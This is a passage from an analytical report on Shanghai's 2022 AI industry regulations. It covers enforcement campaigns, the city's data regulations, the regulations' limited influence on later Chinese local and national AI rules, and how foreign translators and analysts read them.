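| AI agents or products removed or penalised | About 2,700 agents | Over 14,000 agents | Not given | Over 14,000 products |

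The 2026 Shanghai figures come from MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) for the first phase and from Jiemian, a Shanghai news site, for the second. The national figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

If the figures are taken at face value, Shanghai accounted for about four-fifths of the content removed across China in the first phase and roughly 70 percent of the accounts. Some of this is plausible, since the office oversees platforms based in Shanghai, and several of them have users across the country. But Shanghai reported as many AI agents as the national regulator counted websites, apps and agents combined, even though Beijing had also removed AI apps, so the two regulators probably counted differently. The sixfold rise in removed content between 2025 and the first phase of 2026 is also weak evidence of growing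 misuse, because the two campaigns had different targets and lengths.

The June 2026 announcement cites the central regulator's "unified deployment" (统一部署) as the basis for the campaign and doesn't mention the Shanghai AI Regulations. Article 6 of the regulations makes the cyberspace office responsible for supervising online content, but the office would have had to join the national campaign anyway. The campaigns enforce standards similar to Article 67's, since many of their targets overlap with it, especially privacy and deep synthesis, but they would probably have looked much the same if Shanghai had never passed an AI law.

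National rules also set the standards for labelling AI-generated content. They took effect on 1 September 2025, and in April 2026 regulators punished three online platforms for breaking them. The measures were fairly mild and included inquiries, warnings and orders to correct the problem, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Shanghai's market regulator cited the same rules in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), its reply to a city legislator, Liu Chen, who had asked what it was doing about malicious uses of AI. It also described a policy against people who make a living from compensation claims, some of whom use AI to fake their evidence. The regulator had issued this policy with seven other city bodies, including the high court and the police. The police and other departments were helping shopping platforms improve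 the algorithms that detect such claims.

### The data regulations of 2021

The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *上海市数据条例* (2021), or Shanghai Data Regulations, give people much more specific rights than the AI law does. The Standing Committee adopted the 91 articles on 25 November 2021, and they took effect on 1 January 2022. China Daily's *Shanghai rules protect safety of digital data* (Xing, 2022) describes them as the first regulation by a provincial legislature to protect personal data and promote its orderly exchange. Unlike the AI law, they cite the laws they are based on, including the national Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. The city's cyberspace office is responsible for enforcing them, according to DataGuidance's *Shanghai*.

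Organisations need a person's consent to process personal information, unless national law provides otherwise. They must first explain in clear language who they are, why they want the information and how long they will keep it. They can't refuse service to someone who withholds consent, unless the service needs the information. People can have errors in their information corrected, and can have the information deleted once they withdraw consent or the organisation no longer needs it. Organisations can process biometric information only if they have a specific purpose, a sufficient need and the person's separate consent.

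Article 23 of the data regulations covers cameras and identification devices in places such as shopping centres, parks, hotels, housing compounds and office buildings. Owners may install them only where public safety requires it, and must put up clear signs. They may use the images only for public safety unless the person separately agrees to another use. They can't make face recognition or a similar system the only way to enter, so a housing compound with a face-recognition gate must also let residents in another way, such as with a card. For most residents, this is probably a more useful protection than anything in Article 68 of the AI law.

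The next article covers automated decisions. Besides the rules on prices and explanations, it requires companies that send personalised recommendations or advertising to offer either an option that isn't based on the recipient's personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. Much of this repeats the national Personal Information Protection Law, so the article's main local value may be that it puts the rules in one place.

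The data regulations have a liability chapter, but it sets no fines for companies either. Article 86 defers to the penalties in national laws. The chapter also provides that officials who give public data to companies outside the legal channels face correction orders and, in serious cases, discipline. Penalties are recorded on the city's public credit platform, where other departments can act on them. If an organisation violates many people's rights in handling their information, prosecutors or the city's consumer protection committee can sue. A similar clause in the AI law would have helped with price discrimination, where each customer loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

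### How AI companies get data

The AI law relies heavily on the other half of the data regulations, which covers the use of data. Public data is data that government bodies, public institutions and providers of services such as water, power and transport collect in their work. SHINE's *New city law regulates how government handles your data* explained the three categories of access when the data regulations passed.

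| Category | What it covers | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditionally open | All public data outside the other two categories | Anyone |
| Conditionally open | Data that needs strong security or processing ability, is time-sensitive or requires continuous access | People and organisations that apply through the city's data platform |
| Not open | Personal information, business secrets and data that the law keeps closed | Nobody outside, unless the data is made safe or the people concerned agree |

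The economic department set out the details on 31 December 2022 in its *Implementation Rules of Shanghai Municipality on Open Public Data* (2022). The city can also authorise a company to develop products from public data inside a secure environment on an official platform, after officials and experts have assessed the legality and security risks of the planned use.

The regulations provide for an exchange for private data, the Shanghai Data Exchange in Pudong. It writes trading rules, checks that transactions comply with the law, and handles registration and settlement. Companies can also trade directly with each other, and they set their own prices. They can't sell data that infringes privacy or endangers national security, or data whose lawful owners haven't agreed to the sale.

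Article 18 of the AI law builds on both systems. Its list of public datasets works "through the mechanism of open public data", and its clause on trading data relies on the exchange. Article 17 helps developers turn raw data into training data. It encourages tools and standards for annotation (labelling data for a model to learn from), a big data laboratory for AI training and a large AI database. It also has the economic department survey what data the industry holds. Neither article relaxes the rules on personal information.

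The company with the diagnosis system, for instance, may want scans from Shanghai's public hospitals to train its model. These scans are public data because the hospitals are public institutions, and Article 18 makes public health a priority field. But scans that identify patients are personal information, so they start out closed. The hospital would have to remove the identifying details or get the patients' agreement before the scans could move to the conditional category. The company could then apply for them through the city's platform. To sell a labelled set of those scans on the exchange later, it would need the right to do so, and the exchange would check the sale for compliance.

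## Did the regulations shape later Chinese rules, and how were they read abroad?

The Shanghai AI Regulations had some influence on later local laws, but there is no good evidence that they influenced national ones. The best evidence of influence is a statement from a drafter, or an official report, that names Shanghai as a source. Similar provisions or wording are weaker evidence, because drafters across China work from the same national policies and share many stock phrases. A later date alone is very weak evidence.

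### The local laws of 2026

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI laws in 2022, and the next large group of local AI laws came almost four years later. Outlook Weekly, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, surveyed them in *AI立法地方探路* (October 2026). The table combines its account with local reports.

| Place | Stage reached in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Suzhou (Jiangsu) | Adopted 1 September, approved by the province 30 September, in force 1 December |
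| Guangzhou (Guangdong) | Adopted by early November |
| Jiangsu province | First reading in July, second planned for November, final vote planned for early 2027 |
| Nanjing (Jiangsu) | First reading in late June |
| Wuxi (Jiangsu) | At the first-reading stage by October |
| Xiamen (Fujian) | Draft submitted to the city's legislature in October |
| Hangzhou (Zhejiang) | Public comment in August, first reading still to come in October |
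| Guangdong province | Public comment by September, first reading still to come in October |

*江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台* (2026), in Jiangsu's Party newspaper Xinhua Daily, gives Suzhou's dates, and Yangtse Evening Post gives the province's timetable. An article that Shanghai's cyberspace office shared in November reported Guangzhou's adoption. Jiangsu plans to put its law to the full provincial congress, a more prestigious route than Shanghai's law took through the Standing Committee.

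The long gap suggests that other places did not rush to copy Shanghai. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Outlook Weekly that the 2022 laws, written before the public had heard of large models, focused on helping the industry get started. By 2026 drafters also had national rules on generative AI and AI ethics to work from.

Jiangsu is the clearest case of influence. Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026) reported that the provincial draft drew on the experience of Shanghai, but also of Shenzhen and other places, to define the AI industry, because no national law defined it. The draft's definition covers software and hardware development and production, system applications and integrated services. Shanghai's Article 2 lists the same activities in the same order and almost the same words.

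But this borrowing concerns which companies count as part of the industry, and doesn't directly affect how the province controls risk. *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations* (Schildkraut and Zhang, 2023), written by a then senior counsel and a former associate at the US law firm Arnold & Porter, traced both cities' definitions of AI itself to a 2018 Chinese white paper on standards. Shanghai's definition follows the white paper almost word for word, so a later law that repeats it may have taken it from the white paper rather than from Shanghai.

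Suzhou's law is weaker evidence of Shanghai's influence. Its principles include putting people first and using AI for good, which sound much like Article 4 of Shanghai's law, but these are common official phrases, and Xinhua Daily did not mention Shanghai as a model. Suzhou's law has 61 articles and covers safety governance, but its most publicised clause supports "one-person companies", start-ups in which a single founder relies heavily on AI. Shanghai's law does not cover such companies.

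### What the newer laws do about risk

Outlook Weekly describes the 2026 drafts as continuing the graded model of Shenzhen and Shanghai. It summarises that model as advance evaluation and risk warnings for high-risk AI, with prior disclosure and later control for the rest. This summary mixes the two laws. The treatment of high-risk AI comes from Shenzhen's law, while "later control" is Shanghai's wording; Shenzhen's law has later tracking instead. The summary omits Shanghai's list management for high-risk AI.

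Even so, this is fairly good evidence that Shanghai's approach to lower-risk products had become one of the ideas circulating among drafters. The magazine's reporters, who interviewed people working on the drafts, made the link. Without a drafter's account of where a clause originated, it is hard to separate Shanghai's contribution from Shenzhen's, which came first and was more detailed.

Another possible source was the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, well before either Chinese city legislated. The final act, which Ding Xiaodong (2024), a law professor at Renmin University, translated into Chinese, bans certain practices, places specific duties on high-risk systems and sets transparency rules for some others. Shanghai's law similarly distinguishes between forbidden uses, reviewed products and disclosed products, but it lacks the EU's definitions and detailed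 duties. Graded regulation was also familiar within China, where the national Data Security Law of 2021 already required graded protection of data.

The newer drafts try to specify what determines the grade, which Article 65 left open. According to Outlook Weekly, they put more weight on how and where people use a product. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of Hangzhou's development and reform commission, said the level of supervision should depend on the application, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and should change over time. Under such a rule, the shopping chatbot from the earlier example could move to a higher grade when it began recommending medicines. Dong also said the draft left room for a more detailed risk list, so Hangzhou may yet adopt something like Shanghai's list management.

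Drafts in Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies test new technologies of uncertain risk within set limits. This resembles the sandbox in Shanghai's Article 65, and Outlook Weekly also calls it a sandbox. The resemblance is weak evidence that the two cities copied Shanghai, because financial regulators in China and elsewhere were using sandboxes before Shanghai did.

On several other points the drafts go beyond Shanghai's law:

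- **Explanations.** Jiangsu's draft would require AI providers in areas such as healthcare, finance and justice to explain a decision that may affect a person's rights or the public interest, if someone entitled to an explanation asks. Under Shanghai's Article 16, explaining an algorithm is voluntary. The compulsory version is closer to Shenzhen's.
- **Safety controls.** Guangzhou's August draft would forbid the use of self-driving or medical AI without an effective way to intervene, according to Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *广州拟为人工智能立法*. It would also forbid causing AI to generate false information. Shanghai's Article 67 bans products that endanger users but doesn't require any particular safeguard.
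- **Jobs.** Hangzhou's draft addresses employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious dismissals, and tells officials to monitor the effects on employment. Article 69 in Shanghai covers discrimination by software used in hiring and management, but not the replacement of workers.
- **Generative AI.** Drafts in Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou would make providers take technical measures against illegal content, review what their systems produce and prepare for emergencies. Shanghai's legislators wrote before ChatGPT and included no such duties.

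Under Guangzhou's August draft, the supplier of the hospital diagnosis system would need a way for someone to intervene when the system went wrong. In Jiangsu, it might have to explain a result to a patient. Shanghai's unfinished risk scheme imposes no comparable duty, although national rules may impose similar ones. The final texts could be weaker than the drafts.

The closest parallel to Shanghai's planned ethics committee is a proposal in Nanjing. Tang Weihua, a city legislator and company executive, asked for Nanjing's law to create a municipal ethics review committee that would examine major public projects before they began (Nanjing Daily, *南京立法护航AI“一人公司”创新创业*, 2026). That committee would be stronger than Shanghai's, which only advises under Article 66. The report doesn't link the proposal to Shanghai or indicate whether the drafters accepted it. Yangtse Evening Post reported that Nanjing's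 62-article draft does have a chapter on safety governance.

Fewer of the later laws seem to have copied Shanghai's no-penalty list. Press accounts of them don't describe an equivalent for minor violations by AI companies. Nanjing, Xiamen and Hangzhou propose to tolerate mistakes in government investment funds, but that protects the officials and managers who choose the investments. Hangzhou comes somewhat closer with an exemption from liability for open-source data, according to *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026), a Hangzhou press report. Drafters may see little need for a special AI list because officials already have discretion over small cases.

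### National filing and ethics rules

China regulates generative AI mainly through national filing rules. A company that offers the public a generative service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register the service with the cyberspace authorities. Shanghai's cyberspace office announces registrations in the city. Shanghai had 157 registered generative AI services by 3 April 2026, seven more than in mid-March, according to Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a “Nascent Industry”* (2026), an English version of an Outlook Weekly article.

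If the shopping chatbot runs on a generative model, its provider therefore has to deal with the national rules, whatever grade the chatbot might receive under Article 65. This partly serves the purpose of Shanghai's "prior disclosure". But the national system did not come from Shanghai's law. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, already included filing. When Shanghai's legislators told the economic department six months later to explore a filing system for algorithm models, they were probably following a national idea.

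The national ethics rules also have a clear origin outside Shanghai. On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) lists their legal basis as the national law on scientific and technological progress, the 2022 national policy on science ethics and the 2023 general ethics review measures. The trial measures don't cite Shanghai. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) shows that the August 2025 draft listed the same three documents, so there is no sign that an earlier version cited Shanghai.

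The measures work differently from Article 66. Universities, research institutes and companies doing AI work with ethical risks must set up their own ethics committees. A project leader submits the research plan, the data sources, an ethical risk assessment and a plan for controlling the risks. At least five committee members meet to consider an ordinary case, and they normally have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or require changes. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and may suspend or end them. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre, which local authorities may establish.

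Some projects need a second examination by government-organised experts. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, lists three kinds:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or physical health
- algorithms that can shape public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

The diagnosis system might not need this second examination if a doctor makes the final decision, but a version that chose treatments by itself probably would. For most Shanghai companies, the city authorities rather than a ministry would organise the experts. The national measures thus give the city a definite role in reviewing risky AI, a role its own ethics committee never had.

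The closer model for the national list of activities that need closer review is the 2023 science ethics measures, which already used a list of high-risk activities and expert re-examination. The national list also somewhat resembles Shanghai's list management. The AI measures came after Shanghai's law and share this broad idea with it, but nothing more specific connects them.

The national ethics and filing systems that Shanghai AI companies must follow also overlap. Under Article 26 of the August 2025 draft, a project could skip the second examination if it already had to go through filing or approval that included ethics requirements. According to Geopolitechs' commentary on the final measures, companies also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm.

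### The scholars' drafts and a national AI law

Academics have proposed national AI laws as well. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of a draft from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The draft's best-known feature is a negative list of AI products and services for which companies would need a permit. For all others, companies would only have to file with the authorities. Article 9 of the Shanghai regulations also uses the term "negative list", but for a list of restricted or forbidden activities.

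The shared name "negative list" is weak evidence of influence because China had used such lists for years to control foreign investment, starting with Shanghai's free-trade zone in 2013. The scholars could easily have adapted the idea without looking at the city's AI law. Their version also resembles Article 65 as much as Article 9, because a product on the list could still be sold if officials approved it.

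AGORA, an American database of AI laws, lists a second group's proposal as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). The proposal gives special attention to "critical AI" and includes penalties. It also treats more dangerous systems more strictly, but its category differs from Shanghai's. Neither proposal is an official bill, so even direct borrowing from Shanghai's regulations would not show that Shanghai had changed national law.

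China still had no comprehensive AI law in autumn 2026, although Outlook Weekly reported that national work on one was speeding up. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the law scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin favoured rules for particular sectors first and a general law once conditions were ready. They saw local legislation and regulatory trials as sources of experience. Article 65 of the Shanghai regulations may provide little of that experience, because the city has apparently never run the scheme.

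Driverless vehicles are a more plausible route for influence. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses autonomous driving and financial AI to describe how local experiments become national standards. Pudong's rules have produced test records, accident procedures and several years of supervised operations, which national regulators could examine. Evidence from a national text or its drafters would still be needed to show that Pudong, rather than Shenzhen or another testing area, provided the model.

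National standards may soon fill part of the gap in Shanghai's risk scheme. In July 2026 a national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, according to China Briefing (2026). If the committee completes it, Shanghai could use the national grades as criteria for its high-risk list.

### Shanghai's own policy in 2026

At a meeting on 24 July 2026, Shanghai's Communist Party committee approved a policy document on making the city a leading centre for AI development and governance. Yicai published the meeting's resolution, which calls for better testing and evaluation of AI, stronger safety supervision, more participation in global governance and better legal safeguards for innovation. It also promises more computing power, training data and financial support. The resolution doesn't mention the 2022 regulations, even where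 it discusses legal safeguards.

That omission doesn't mean the Party has abandoned the law, since resolutions of this kind seldom list individual local regulations and much of the programme continues what the law promotes. The call for stronger supervision could also lead to a revision of the law or to the procedures missing from Article 65.

On 20 November the Standing Committee adopted five regulations and decisions, including new rules on development zones and on turning research into products, as 王 (2026) reported in *助力上海“五个中心”建设 市人大常委会会议表决通过5件法规和决定等*. It also passed the taxi regulation, whose October draft had covered self-driving taxis. None of the five was an AI law. The committee had discussed 11 drafts at the same session, and the nine that 王 (2026) named in *分组审议11项法规草案等 市人大常委会会议继续举行* don't include an amendment to the AI regulations. The city government's 2026 legislative plan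 doesn't include one either, so a revision before 2027 looks very unlikely.

### What foreign readers noticed

The main English translation comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's introduction to *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) describes a plan to gather computing infrastructure, data centres, finance and talent for the city's AI companies, and to use AI in running the city. The introduction fairly describes most of the 72 articles, but it doesn't mention the governance chapter, risk grades, forbidden uses or ethics.

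CSET's introduction to the draft national ethics measures is very different, stressing the duty to check that AI doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. That is understandable, since those measures apply across China and are mainly about control, while Shanghai's law is mainly about industry.

AGORA's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) uses the same translation. The AGORA database belongs to a project at CSET, so the two aren't independent readings. AGORA's short summary mentions "ethical AI practices" and stronger governance and security, but not the risk scheme. Its summary of Shenzhen's law does mention tiered risk assessment and supervision. According to AGORA, a machine wrote the Shanghai summary and an editor has not yet reviewed it.

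The entry also mislabels two dates. Shanghai adopted the law on 22 September 2022 and it took effect on 1 October, but the entry lists these as the dates of proposal and enactment. A reader of the database could conclude that Shanghai passed the law nine days after proposing it.

The translation of the leniency clause in Article 65 is a more serious problem. The English text lets departments write "a list of non-administrative penalties for minor violations", which sounds as if officials may invent other penalties for small offences. The Chinese clause provides for the no-penalty list, so the English version obscures one of the law's main concessions to companies. A less important problem is the phrase "Shanghai bastion" of AI, which sounds more military than the original Chinese, more literally "highland".

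Schildkraut and Zhang paid much more attention to governance. They told companies about the risk grades, the proposed negative list and most of the forbidden uses, and compared Shanghai with Shenzhen. They noted that neither city had decided which products were high-risk, and expected national ethics guidance to influence the details. But their article was mostly about national rules on AI-generated content, and it left out Shanghai's ethics committee and no-penalty list.

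They also thought high-risk products would probably need a compliance review before going on the market. This is a reasonable guess, and Shenzhen's law requires evaluation beforehand, but Shanghai's Article 65 doesn't specify when the review takes place. Their conclusion that China had moved ahead of the EU and the United States in regulating AI was defensible in April 2023, when the EU was still debating its act, but it now looks too generous to Shanghai's risk scheme. The EU adopted detailed duties for high-risk systems in June 2024, while Shanghai has apparently still not written the procedures for its own high-risk products.
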